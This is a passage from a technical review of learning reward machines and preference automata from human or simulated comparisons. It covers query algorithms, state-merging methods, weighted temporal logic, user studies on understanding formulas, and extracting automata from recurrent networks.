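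Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024) themselves call this model of preferences simplistic. In *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, they introduce a successor, QUINTIC, which can also score a sequence by the sum, the discounted sum or the product of its outputs. With a plain sum, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, as in the Bradley–Terry examples. The learner must be told in advance which formula the judge uses.

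Sums make the learning problem harder because two sequences can have equal totals, such as x₁ + x₂ = x₃ + x₄, without any particular pair of variables being equal. QUINTIC therefore tries merging variables and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. It still finds the smallest correct machine, but Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that a complete search takes a lot of computation.

REMAP also requires the teacher to give the true value of each counterexample sequence. With only two possible outputs, 0 and 1, this adds nothing, because a counterexample shows that the predicted value is wrong, so the true value must be the other one. With three or more, comparisons can't provide this information. Suppose that breaking the plant is worth 0, delivering cold coffee 1 and delivering hot coffee 10. Changing the middle value to 9 leaves every comparison the same, but it can change what the agent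 should do. If the agent can either deliver cold coffee safely or take a route with an even chance of hot coffee or a broken plant, the risky route is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it when cold coffee is worth 1 but not when it is worth 9.

Hsiung and colleagues also define a looser form of equivalence, which requires the machine only to order sequences correctly, but they don't use it in their analysis. They mention weaker feedback, in which the teacher says only that the proposed value is wrong, though their theorems and experiments assume that the teacher reveals the correct value. The argument for preference queries is that people find it easier to compare sequences than to assign them numbers, so it is awkward that the teacher must still supply some numbers.

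Like any reward machine, REMAP needs a labelling function. It also needs the possible outputs and their order to be specified. Each question depends on earlier answers, so the judge has to be available throughout, and learning from a fixed set of comparisons requires a different method.

### Mixing comparisons with labels

If labels are more informative and comparisons are easier, a learner could use both. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2023) develops this idea with an algorithm that learns which sequences are acceptable, so its automata have only two classes. The user assigns a weight to each kind of question, and the algorithm is designed to keep the total weight of its questions low.

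In each round, a solver finds up to two automata that fit all the answers so far. The algorithm then picks the membership query and the preference query that would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case, and chooses between them based on how much effort each takes and how useful each kind of query has been. It also makes equivalence queries, which in practice rely on sampling.

Shah and colleagues assume less about preferences than REMAP does. A judge must never prefer an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one, but may prefer one acceptable sequence to another, or say that two sequences can't be compared. Their method would therefore still work with a judge who prefers quick deliveries to slow ones, whereas REMAP would need a separate output value for every level of speed.

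In the main experiment, a robot already knows that it must reach a charging tile and avoid lava. It has to learn that after stepping in water it must visit a dryer before it recharges. As in the REMAP tests, a program answered the questions. Each time the cost of a membership query doubled, the algorithm replaced some of these queries with comparisons, using an average of 2.03 comparisons for each query replaced. A standard version of L* needed 11 membership queries on the same task. The mixed method needed fewer than 11 once a membership query cost four times as much as a comparison, but it asked more questions in total.

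Shah and colleagues also tested seven standard automata called the Tomita languages. The table shows the average number of queries when a membership query is weighted eight times as heavily as a comparison. The last two columns multiply each number by its weight and leave out equivalence queries, which both methods used equally often.

| Language | Membership queries only | Mixed: membership | Mixed: comparisons | Cost, membership only | Cost, mixed |
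|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

Mixing halves the cost for language 5 but raises it for languages 4 and 7, even when a comparison is assigned a much lower cost than a label. The algorithm chooses one question at a time and doesn't account for the fact that a long series of low-cost comparisons will cost more than a few labels. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that its question selection could be improved.

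Scaling tests confirm that the number of states is a poor guide to how many queries REMAP needs. A 40-state automaton that checks whether a string's length is a multiple of 40 took about 11 membership queries, 31 comparisons and 23 equivalence queries. An extended version of language 4 with only six states took about 24 membership queries and 219 comparisons. The 40-state automaton has a single input symbol, and its counterexamples were very informative.

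Unlike REMAP, this method also has a way to handle mistakes by the judge. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one, the solver can identify the conflicting answers. The algorithm then drops them or asks the judge to correct them. In a test on language 6, the number of queries rose with the share of wrong answers, because the learner had to replace the information it had discarded. A wrong answer that contradicts nothing stays in the data, and the learner can find it only by asking extra questions.

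## Learning a preference automaton from a fixed set of comparisons

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents an algorithm that, unlike REMAP, can learn from comparisons that have already been collected. The input is a list of pairs of event sequences, called words. Each pair is labeled with which word is better, or with the fact that the two are equally good or can't be compared. The output is a preference automaton, which is a deterministic finite automaton whose states carry ranks. The ranks are partially ordered, so two different ranks may be incomparable.

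### Bob's garden

The main example comes from Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*. Bob has a bee robot that pollinates tulips (t), daisies (d) and orchids (o). Its battery may run out before it finishes, and tulips don't live as long as the other flowers, so Bob cares about the order. He distinguishes four outcomes:

- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower
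- p₂: at least two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids
- p₃: only tulips
- p₄: only daisies, only orchids or nothing

Bob likes p₁ best and p₄ least, but he won't rank p₂ against p₃. An automaton with six states can represent this:

| State | Rank | after t | after d | after o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p₄ | Tulips only | Daisies only | Orchids only |
| Tulips only | p₃ | no change | Tulips, then more | Tulips, then more |
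| Daisies only | p₄ | Others, then more | no change | Others, then more |
| Orchids only | p₄ | Others, then more | Others, then more | no change |
| Tulips, then more | p₁ | no change | no change | no change |
| Others, then more | p₂ | no change | no change | no change |

We compare two flights by running both through the table and looking up the ranks of their final states. The flight td ends in p₁ and od ends in p₂, so td is better. The flight tt ends in p₃, so it can't be compared with od. Unlike the values in REMAP, these ranks describe the whole flight so far, so a final moment of waiting makes no difference.

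A single Bradley–Terry score can't represent Bob's refusal to rank p₂ against p₃. Equal scores would give a prediction of 50%, but they would also mean that the two are equally good, which is a stronger claim than that Bob won't rank them. Suppose that among the p₂ flights Bob prefers those that start with daisies, but he still won't rank either kind against tulips only. The score for tulips only would then have to equal two different scores. Making rewards depend on history doesn't solve this, because even a transformer like *PrefMMT* adds those rewards into one score.

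Two scores would be enough for the garden. One could rank the outcomes p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ and the other p₁, p₃, p₂, p₄. A flight would count as better only if both scores agreed, so p₂ and p₃ would be incomparable. Rahmani and colleagues cite a proof that finitely many such rankings can reproduce any partial order over a finite set. A neural network with several outputs could therefore represent incomparable outcomes, although the standard recipe of Christiano and colleagues discards the answer when a person calls two outcomes incomparable.

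The robot still has to choose what to do. Rahmani and colleagues give it three goals: a high probability of p₁, of "p₁ or p₂" and of "p₁ or p₃". One of their policies gives probabilities of 11%, 80% and 29%, and another gives 24%, 25% and 98%, so neither is better on all three. They compute a policy by maximising a weighted sum of the three probabilities, which gives every outcome a single value after all. With weights of 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12, for example, p₁ is worth 1, p₂ 0.41, p₃ 0.12 and p₄ 0. The partial order therefore only postpones the trade-off between p₂ and p₃, but this is useful because Bob can change the weights later without answering any new comparisons.

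### From answers to an automaton

Rahmani and Fu adapt a method from 1992 called RPNI, which learns ordinary automata from accepted and rejected strings. Their version has three stages:

1. **Derive the ranks.** Words connected by "equally good" answers, directly or through a chain, form a group, and each group is a rank. If the judge prefers a word in one group to a word in another, the first group's rank is higher.
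2. **Build a prefix tree.** Every word in the data gets a state, and so does every beginning of a word. States for compared words take those words' ranks, and the others stay blank.
3. **Merge states.** The algorithm goes through the states from the shortest word to the longest and tries to merge each one with the earlier states in turn. If the merged state has two destinations for the same event, the algorithm merges those as well, and so on. If two different ranks would end up in one state, it cancels the merge and tries the next candidate.

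Suppose Bob has compared five flights: the empty flight, d, t, td and tt. He says that d is as good as the empty flight, that tt is as good as t, that t is better than d, and that td is better than t. These four answers give three ranks, which determine how all ten pairs compare. The prefix tree has five states. The algorithm merges d with the start, since they have the same rank and nothing contradicts the merge. It can't merge t with the start because their ranks differ, and it can't merge td with any other state because no other flight has the same rank. It then merges tt with t.

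The automaton now has three states and a loop that keeps it in the state for t on further visits to the tulips. It can therefore rank ttttd, which nobody has judged, as highly as td. *Human in the Loop* (2017) explains that a prefix tree covers only a finite set of sequences, and that merging generalizes by turning repeated patterns into loops.

But merging d with the start was a mistake. The automaton now ignores daisies at the beginning of a flight, so it treats dt as if the robot had pollinated only tulips. Adding dt to the comparisons as a sixth flight fixes this. If Bob says that dt is better than d, worse than td and impossible to compare with t, then dt gets its own rank. Merging d with the start would then force dt and t into one state, so the algorithm rejects the merge.

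The algorithm never uses the answer "can't be compared". It leaves two ranks incomparable whenever no chain of answers puts one above the other. A question that nobody asked therefore has the same effect as one that Bob answered with "can't be compared", which is a weakness when comparisons are scarce.

### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

If the judge is consistent, the prefix tree fits all the comparisons, but it can't rank a new sequence, so a small automaton is more useful. Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons.

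Checking a proposed automaton is easy, because it only requires running both words of each pair through it. The proof that finding one is hard starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether some ordinary automaton with at most k states accepts every string in one list and rejects every string in another. The proof turns the two lists into comparisons by treating strings in the same list as equally good and every string to be accepted as better than every string to be rejected. A preference automaton with k states fits these comparisons exactly when an ordinary automaton with k states fits the lists. A fast method for the preference problem would therefore solve the known hard problem quickly too.

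Trying every possible transition table is impractical even for the garden, where six states and three events allow 6¹⁸ of them, about 100 trillion. According to *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026), which is about probabilistic automata, this kind of difficulty has led researchers to develop various search strategies. A common one is to score every possible merge and carry out the best. Rahmani and Fu instead accept the first merge that causes no contradiction and never undo it.

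That is fast, and it gives the right answer if the data rule out every wrong merge. Rahmani and Fu call a sample characteristic if it meets four conditions:

- Its words, or their beginnings, cover every transition of the true automaton.
- If two of the short words that the algorithm might merge lead to different states, the data contain a common continuation that tells them apart, as t did for d and the start.
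- At least one compared word ends in each state.
- The answers, chained together, give the correct relation between every two words in the sample.

From a characteristic sample, the algorithm provably recovers the smallest correct automaton in time

O(m³|Σ|² + |S|³)

where m is the total length of the words, |Σ| the number of events and |S| the number of comparisons. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, which covers all samples, including those that leave room for a wrong merge.

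A characteristic sample can be small. For the garden, 22 answers about 21 words are enough. The words are the empty word, the three words of one event, the nine words of two events, and ddo, dod, doo, dot, ood, tdd, tdo and tdt. Seventeen "equally good" answers connect the words within each rank, four preferences put the ranks in order, and one "can't be compared" separates p₂ from p₃. But one needs to know the automaton to choose these answers, and for the same reason nobody can check whether a set of human comparisons is characteristic.

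*Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) proves that characteristic samples of polynomial size also exist for automata whose transitions cover ranges of values instead of single symbols. Such automata might suit a robot's numerical sensors, but the method learns from accepted and rejected sequences, not from comparisons.

### How many comparisons the experiments used

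Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on random words, and a program that had access to Bob's automaton gave the answers. They built each word one letter at a time, with a 25% chance each of adding t, d or o and a 25% chance of stopping. They then compared each word with either a third or half of the others, and drew ten samples of each size.

They don't explain how they count pairs. The table assumes that each pair counts once and that each word is compared with a third or half of the others, so n words give n(n − 1)/6 or n(n − 1)/4 comparisons. If a third of the others were instead drawn at random for each word separately, there would be about two thirds more distinct pairs. With halves, there would be about 50% more.

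| Words | Comparisons (a third) | Automaton recovered | Comparisons (half) | Automaton recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 410 | 1 of 10 | 610 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 1,650 | 3 of 10 | 2,500 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6,600 | 6 of 10 | 10,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 15,000 | 3 of 10 | 22,400 | 7 of 10 |
| 400 | 26,600 | 4 of 10 | 39,900 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 | 41,600 | 4 of 10 | 62,400 | 9 of 10 |
| 600 | 59,900 | 8 of 10 | 89,900 | 9 of 10 |
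| 700 | 81,600 | 9 of 10 | 122,300 | 10 of 10 |

As the theorem guarantees, the algorithm succeeded on every characteristic sample. It also succeeded on some others, including three of the 100-word samples, none of which was characteristic. Even with 700 words, it took less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

The number of answers is a much bigger problem. At ten seconds each, 1,650 comparisons would take a person more than four and a half hours, with a 30% chance of success. The 10,000 comparisons that worked nine times out of ten would take about 28 hours. The Preference Transformer used at most 1,000 comparisons per dataset, though its tasks were different and didn't require it to recover a rule exactly. Rahmani and Fu count only perfect recovery as success, so a failed automaton in the table may still rank most pairs of flights correctly.

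More words didn't always help. With a third of the pairs compared, the algorithm recovered the automaton from six of the 200-word samples but only three of the 300-word samples. With only ten samples per row, chance could explain some of this difference. But seven of the 300-word samples failed the condition that the answers must settle every pair, and none failed any other condition. The cause may be the rare flights that visit only tulips. A sample of 300 different words would contain about four of these. If each pair has a one-in-three chance of being in the data, a given tulip flight has a 30% chance of not being compared with any of the other three. The algorithm would then put it in a rank by itself and not merge it with them. Comparing half of the pairs cuts this chance to 12.5%. It therefore seems better to compare a moderate number of words thoroughly than to keep adding new ones.

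Rahmani and Fu also note that the algorithm must start from scratch whenever a new comparison arrives. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* describes an incremental algorithm from 1996, related to RPNI, that splits states when a new example conflicts with the current automaton.

### What one wrong answer does

The program in these experiments never made a mistake, but a person might. Suppose Bob is tired and answers "equally good" for td and d, one of the best flights and one of the worst. The algorithm groups words by such answers, so it puts all p₁ and p₄ words in a single rank. States that should stay apart can then merge. The order also becomes circular, since the combined rank is both above and below p₃. No number of correct answers can separate the two groups again.

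If Bob instead reverses a preference and says that d is better than td, the groups stay the same and the algorithm still finds the right states. But p₄ is now above p₁ as well as below it, and chaining the answers makes the whole order circular. This error would be easier to repair, because a large sample contains many comparisons between p₁ and p₄ words, and a majority vote could settle which rank is higher. The sample of 22 answers lacks these repeated comparisons, so its small size would be a disadvantage with a real judge.

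A network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts more gradually. If judges see the same pair ten times and choose A nine times, the loss is lowest when the network predicts A with 90% probability, a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same score. Each answer has a limited effect, because the gradient of its loss with respect to the score difference is the gap between the predicted probability and the answer (coded as 0 or 1), which is at most 1.

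A penalty on large rewards can stop unanimous answers from pushing the scores ever further apart. *DIP-RL* (2023), which infers preferences from human demonstrations in Minecraft, uses one and reports that such restraints were necessary for stable learning.

Even with the probabilistic loss, a large network that sees each pair only once can memorise a wrong answer and apply it to similar segments. A prediction of 50% is also ambiguous, because it could mean that two outcomes are equally good, that judges disagree about them, or that Bob can't compare them.

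### Merging with some tolerance for errors

Merging algorithms can also allow for noise. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes a software library for learning automata, sketches a version for data with wrong labels. This version counts how many observations in the merged automaton differ from the most common one in the same situation, then calculates how likely that many mismatches would be if they were all errors. It rejects the merge if this probability is below a chosen threshold, rather than at the first conflict.

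For example, suppose that 5% of labels are wrong and a merge combines 40 observations. Four or more mismatches would happen by chance about 14% of the time, so the merge could go ahead. Ten or more would happen by chance only about once in 50,000 merges, so the states are almost certainly different. The method needs an estimate of the error rate and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but a person probably makes more mistakes when the two options are close in value.

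This test wouldn't be enough to protect a preference automaton, because a false "equally good" answer corrupts the ranks before the merging starts. The ranking step would also need to tolerate errors, perhaps by requiring several such answers before joining two groups. Shah and colleagues' method can discard answers that contradict each other, but it chooses its own questions and learns only two classes. No noise-tolerant version of Rahmani and Fu's algorithm seems to exist yet.

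### No test on the same comparisons

There also seems to be no published experiment that trains a neural sequence reward model and an automaton learner on the same comparisons, whether the answers come from people or from a program. Some studies combine parts of the two approaches. *RLAF* (2025) fits a reward function to preferences generated by a known automaton, but doesn't learn an automaton from them. *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, by Smith and Wang, builds a weighted automaton from real human preferences and uses it to guide an agent.

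The garden would be a good first test because its true automaton is known. Researchers could train an LSTM, a transformer and the merging algorithm on the same 1,650 comparisons, then reverse 1% or 5% of the answers and retrain them. Testing all three on new pairs of much longer flights would show whether the automaton's advantage on long sequences outweighs its sensitivity to errors. Counting correctly ranked pairs would be fairer than requiring perfect recovery of the automaton, which can't be shown for a network.

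## Symbolic models with real people: giving feedback and reading the result

A program supplied all the feedback in the tests of REMAP, Shah and colleagues' mixed queries, and Rahmani and Fu's merging algorithm. A few studies have instead asked people to train or check a symbolic model.

### A weighted automaton from human preferences

Smith and Wang asked people to choose between pairs of behaviours in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects. They used these choices to build a weighted finite automaton, which tracks the agent's progress through the task and shapes its learning.

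A weighted finite automaton has a number on every transition, and a starting weight and a final weight for every state. The value of an event sequence is the sum, over all its possible paths through the automaton, of the product of the weights along each path, including the starting and final weights. In the coffee task, suppose every transition has weight 1, so that only the final weights matter: 0 for "no coffee yet", 0.5 for "carrying coffee", 1 for "delivered" and 0 for "plant broken". The sequence "coffee" is then worth 0.5, and "coffee, office" is worth 1. If the agent's reward at each step is the change in value, it earns 0.5 for fetching the coffee and 0.5 more for delivering it, but loses 0.5 if it breaks the plant on the way. The purpose of this shaping is to give an agent that explores at random some reward halfway through the task.

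Adding over paths also lets a weighted automaton count. In an automaton with two states, each coffee order can either leave a path in the first state or move it to the second, where it stays. After seven orders, seven paths end in the second state. Two states are enough to count any number of orders, which no ordinary reward machine can do. But the automaton is then in both states at once, which makes it harder to read.

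One standard way to learn such an automaton starts from a table like the one in L*, with numbers in the cells. For the coffee task without the plant, it looks like this:

| Events so far | Value now | Value after "office" | Value after "coffee, office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee, office | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here, only a completed delivery has any value. No row is a weighted sum of the other two, and no other history produces a new row, so the smallest weighted automaton has three states. As with REMAP, the difficulty is that comparisons give only the order of the values. *WFA-IRL* (2021), which also learns weighted automata in Minigrid, uses scores instead. For each task, it uses 32 expert trajectories with a score of 1 and 128 failed ones with a score of 0.

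Smith and Wang report in their abstract that limited human feedback enabled agents to learn ordered tasks they otherwise would not have learned. The abstract doesn't explain how they turn comparisons into weights, give the number of participants or comparisons, or mention a competing method. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much feedback a person would have to give.

### Learning only the weights of a formula

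Another way to reduce the work is to write down the structure of the task in advance. Temporal logic is a formal language for this, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Linear temporal logic applies them to yes-or-no events like "coffee". Signal temporal logic applies them to measured quantities, such as a robot's position, and adds time limits.

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, fix a formula in signal temporal logic and learn only how much weight to give its parts. Each basic condition has a score that is positive when the trajectory meets it and negative when it doesn't. The scores combine as follows, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two conditions and w₁ and w₂ are their weights:

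score of "1 and 2" = min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

score of "1 or 2" = max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

"Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. All weights are positive, so multiplying by them never changes a sign. An "and" takes the minimum of its parts, which is positive if both are positive and negative if either is negative. The same reasoning works for "or" and for every level of a longer formula. The weights therefore can't change whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, and every trajectory that satisfies it outranks every one that violates it. If a judge prefers the violating trajectory, the algorithm can't fit that answer.

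The table applies this to the formula "always avoid the plant, and eventually reach the office", with invented scores:

| Trajectory | Avoids plant | Reaches office | Total, equal weights | Total, office weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close to the plant | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps clear, only just reaches the office | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hits the plant, reaches the office | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
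| Keeps clear, never arrives | 3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

The signs are the same in both columns of totals, as guaranteed, but with the larger office weight, hitting the plant ranks above failing to arrive. The guarantee applies to the formula as a whole, so once a trajectory violates any part of it, the learned weights determine which violation is worse. Someone who wants safety to come first would need to treat the safety condition separately.

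The weights are also hard to interpret as the relative importance of each part, which is how Karagulle and colleagues describe them. Quadrupling the office weight made the distance from the plant decide between the two successful trajectories, because a minimum depends on whichever part scores lowest. For failures, a larger weight on a part instead makes that part count for more.

To find the weights that put the most pairs in the right order, Karagulle and colleagues first discard parts of the formula that can't affect a trajectory's total. For example, if an "eventually" has scores of −1, 1 and 2 at three moments, the −1 can never be the maximum, whatever the weights. They then take logarithms, which turn the products of weights and scores into sums. Given enough time, a standard solver can then find the best possible weights.

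In the robot experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within ten seconds, reach a third within the next ten and avoid an unsafe area. Karagulle and colleagues generated ten trajectories from random weights, grouped them into five pairs and made three sets of preferences: an original set, the same set with one answer reversed, and the same set with all five reversed. Each set led to a visibly different route, so the method responds to preferences. But the researchers don't mention a human judge, and five pairs are too few to test whether the weights predict new answers.

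The Formula 1 data came from real races, but the "preferences" were finishing orders. The training data came from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza, and the test data from the 2025 race. The formula covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. When the data included cars that failed to start or finish, the learned weights put 81% of pairs in the right order, compared with an average of 77% for weights found by random search. Without those cars, both methods got about 85%, and the difference between them was less than one of the 153 pairs among 18 cars.

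Adjusting the weights in a fixed formula can't make up for what the formula leaves out. In a race, for example, the lowest total time usually wins, but a formula built from minima and maxima can't add up lap times. Similarly, no choice of weights can make a robot avoid a hazard that isn't in the formula.

### Who writes the formula?

Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs someone who can write temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people with some training do this. The participants were students who had attended lectures on linear temporal logic and used it in coursework, and researchers who had encountered it before. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

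| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 77% | 53% |
| 29 researchers | 85% | 72% |
| 11 students, 2022, thinking aloud | 76% | 53% |

Even the researchers got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, on short sentences about coloured lights. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". In the coffee task, the formula "not plant" applies only to the first moment, so the agent could break the plant on its second step. The formula should be "always not plant".

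*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists several alternatives to writing formulas by hand: structured English, graphical interfaces, translation by language models, and learning from examples of good and bad behaviour. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only has to label executions as acceptable or not. The learner asks about an execution on which its current formula disagrees with another formula that fits the answers so far. In an example with a delivery robot, it found the formula after 16 labels with a plain-language hint and after 20 without one.

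### Teaching a formula with unreliable feedback

Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, tested a similar idea on people without expertise. For each of two studies, they recruited 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A simulated robot moved around a five-by-five grid with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. After every move, the participant clicked a button to approve or disapprove.

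The robot starts with a map of the grid and a list of candidate formulas. It chooses a move that about half of the remaining candidates would recommend, so that either answer from the participant is informative. A candidate that conflicts with the answer gets a strike but stays on the list, in case the participant was wrong. At the end of a lesson, the robot keeps the candidates with the fewest strikes.

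For a complicated mission, people teach the parts first. To make the robot patrol between the table and the fridge, participants most often taught it to go to the table, then to go to the fridge, then to visit the two in order, and finally to repeat this forever. After each lesson, the robot builds new candidate formulas by combining those it has learned.

Of the 14,505 pieces of feedback, 32.7% were wrong according to the researchers' translation of the tasks. Even so, at least 60% of participants succeeded on each of the five complicated missions in the second study. The use of strikes explains part of this success. Suppose that errors are random and that one rival disagrees with the correct formula on every test. The correct formula then has a 67% chance of having fewer strikes than its rival after one test, 86% after nine tests, and 96% after 25. Wang and colleagues also prove that a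 simpler version of the algorithm always succeeds, but only when the error rate is much lower, for example below 10% if it takes five steps to tell two formulas apart.

Some human errors were systematic. In the first study, most participants could teach three of the four basic tasks, but "start at the fridge and stay there" was harder. When the robot started somewhere else, some people approved of its moves towards the fridge. This was a sensible way to teach, but the formula requires the robot to be at the fridge from the beginning, so the feedback supported a different formula. More feedback of the same kind would only have strengthened the evidence for the wrong formula.

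The definition of success was also fairly generous. A learned formula passed if an ideal trainer would approve of at least 90% of the moves it produced. By this measure, "reach the charger" is 98% similar to "reach the charger without touching the table first", because the two lead to nearly the same moves. A robot that had learned nothing about the table would therefore pass, even if the table were a hazard.

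Giving the feedback also took some effort. If all of it came from the 59 missions in the second study, participants made about 246 clicks per mission, though clicking on one move is quicker than comparing two clips. They had to break each mission into parts too, and only 63% of their breakdowns contained everything the robot needed to build the final formula, though some missions with incomplete breakdowns still succeeded.

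### Reading, understanding and finding the fault

In Wang and colleagues' study, participants judged the robot by its moves. Supporters of symbolic models often also claim that people can inspect the model itself. This combines three claims: that the model is readable, that a given person understands it, and that the person would notice if it were wrong.

The claim that symbolic models are readable is the easiest to defend, because every symbol in a formula and every entry in a reward machine's table has a definite meaning, which isn't true of attention weights. But *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable or something similar, and found that none had tested this on people other than the paper's own authors.

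The evidence on how well people understand temporal-logic formulas is mixed. In Greenman and colleagues' study, students and researchers translated 76% to 85% of formulas correctly into English. Many missed that "no plant until office" requires the agent to reach the office eventually. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic could match simple temporal-logic queries with descriptions of behaviour, but some ignored the constraints on what happens along the way.

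Finding a fault is harder, because you have to consider everything the formula allows. Siu and colleagues gave 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formula that restricted a team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, some could lose, or no such plan existed. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

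The participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats and don't give the average accuracy for each. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28). The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

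Most errors involved formulas that allowed a loss, which people usually misjudged, although they were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one. Someone checking a reward machine for the coffee task might do the same, by tracing "coffee, office", seeing a reward of 1 and approving the machine. REMAP's second hypothesis in the coffee example would have passed that check, even though it also rewarded an agent that had broken the plant first.

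In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder. They tested 55 people on a similar game with only two possible answers. Two of the groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a formula to approve it, or one losing route that obeyed it to reject it. One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether each route obeyed the formula.

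| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy aren't significant, and guessing would give 50%. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the formula they were supposed to obey, so some people hadn't understood it. But when a formula was faulty, people who missed the fault were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the formula than people who found the fault. People could understand a formula well enough to obey it and still fail to see what else it allowed. One participant had a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

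Both studies used games that were new to the participants, and engineers who check the same kind of system every day might do better. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study with automaton diagrams or reward-machine tables. The decision trees in the first study come closest, and they didn't help. A table with three rows is shorter than most of the formulas in these experiments, but Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, so it would be risky to assume that people won't make the same kind of oversight with a small machine.

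Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program search for edge cases and show them to the person. This suits automata because a program can follow all their transitions. For the faulty coffee machine, it could list the shortest event sequences that break the plant and still earn a reward, and "plant, coffee, office" would be among the first. The person would then only have to decide whether an agent that did this deserved its reward.

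## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

A program can search a reward machine for edge cases because the machine has a transition table. A neural sequence reward model has no such table, but researchers can try to extract one after training by building a finite automaton that imitates the network. This could combine the strengths of both approaches. People would answer ordinary comparisons, the network would average out some of their mistakes, and the automaton would express the result in a form people can read.

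Researchers have mostly tested extraction on networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. They measure success by fidelity, which is how often the automaton agrees with the network. An automaton with perfect fidelity reproduces the network's mistakes too, so fidelity doesn't measure agreement with the person whose judgements trained the network.

### The network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) runs the L* algorithm with a trained recurrent network as its teacher. Membership queries are easy because the network can classify any string. Equivalence queries are harder because the network and the proposed automaton might disagree on any of infinitely many strings, so the method uses the network's hidden states to search for a disagreement.

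The algorithm divides the space of possible hidden states into regions, starting with a single region that covers the whole space. The regions act as the states of a second, rough automaton. To find where an event leads from a region, the algorithm takes the first hidden state it reached there, feeds the event to the network and checks which region the new hidden state falls into. It then goes through the rough automaton and L*'s hypothesis in parallel. If both are right, each region corresponds to exactly one state of the hypothesis.

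Suppose a network reads the events of the coffee task and outputs 1 when the agent has just delivered coffee and 0 otherwise. Its hidden state is a single number, 0.1 at the start and 0.5 once the agent has coffee. L*'s hypothesis has separate states for these two situations, but the rough automaton has only one region. The event "coffee" therefore leads to a new state in the hypothesis but back to the same region in the rough automaton. To find out which is wrong, the algorithm looks for a continuation, such as "office", for which the hypothesis gives different outputs in the two situations. It then runs "office" and "coffee, office" through the network.

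- If the network outputs 0 and 1, as the hypothesis predicts, the region is too coarse. The algorithm splits it between 0.1 and 0.5.
- If the network's output contradicts the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the hypothesis.

The comparison then starts again. Most splits add only one region, which keeps the search fast. The first split cuts along up to ten dimensions at once, because otherwise the method tends to stop too early with a tiny, wrong automaton.

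Every counterexample is genuine, because the algorithm checks it on the network. Every state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. However, the two automata can agree while the network differs from both, so the method can't prove that the final automaton is correct.

### Small automata, and one with 134 states

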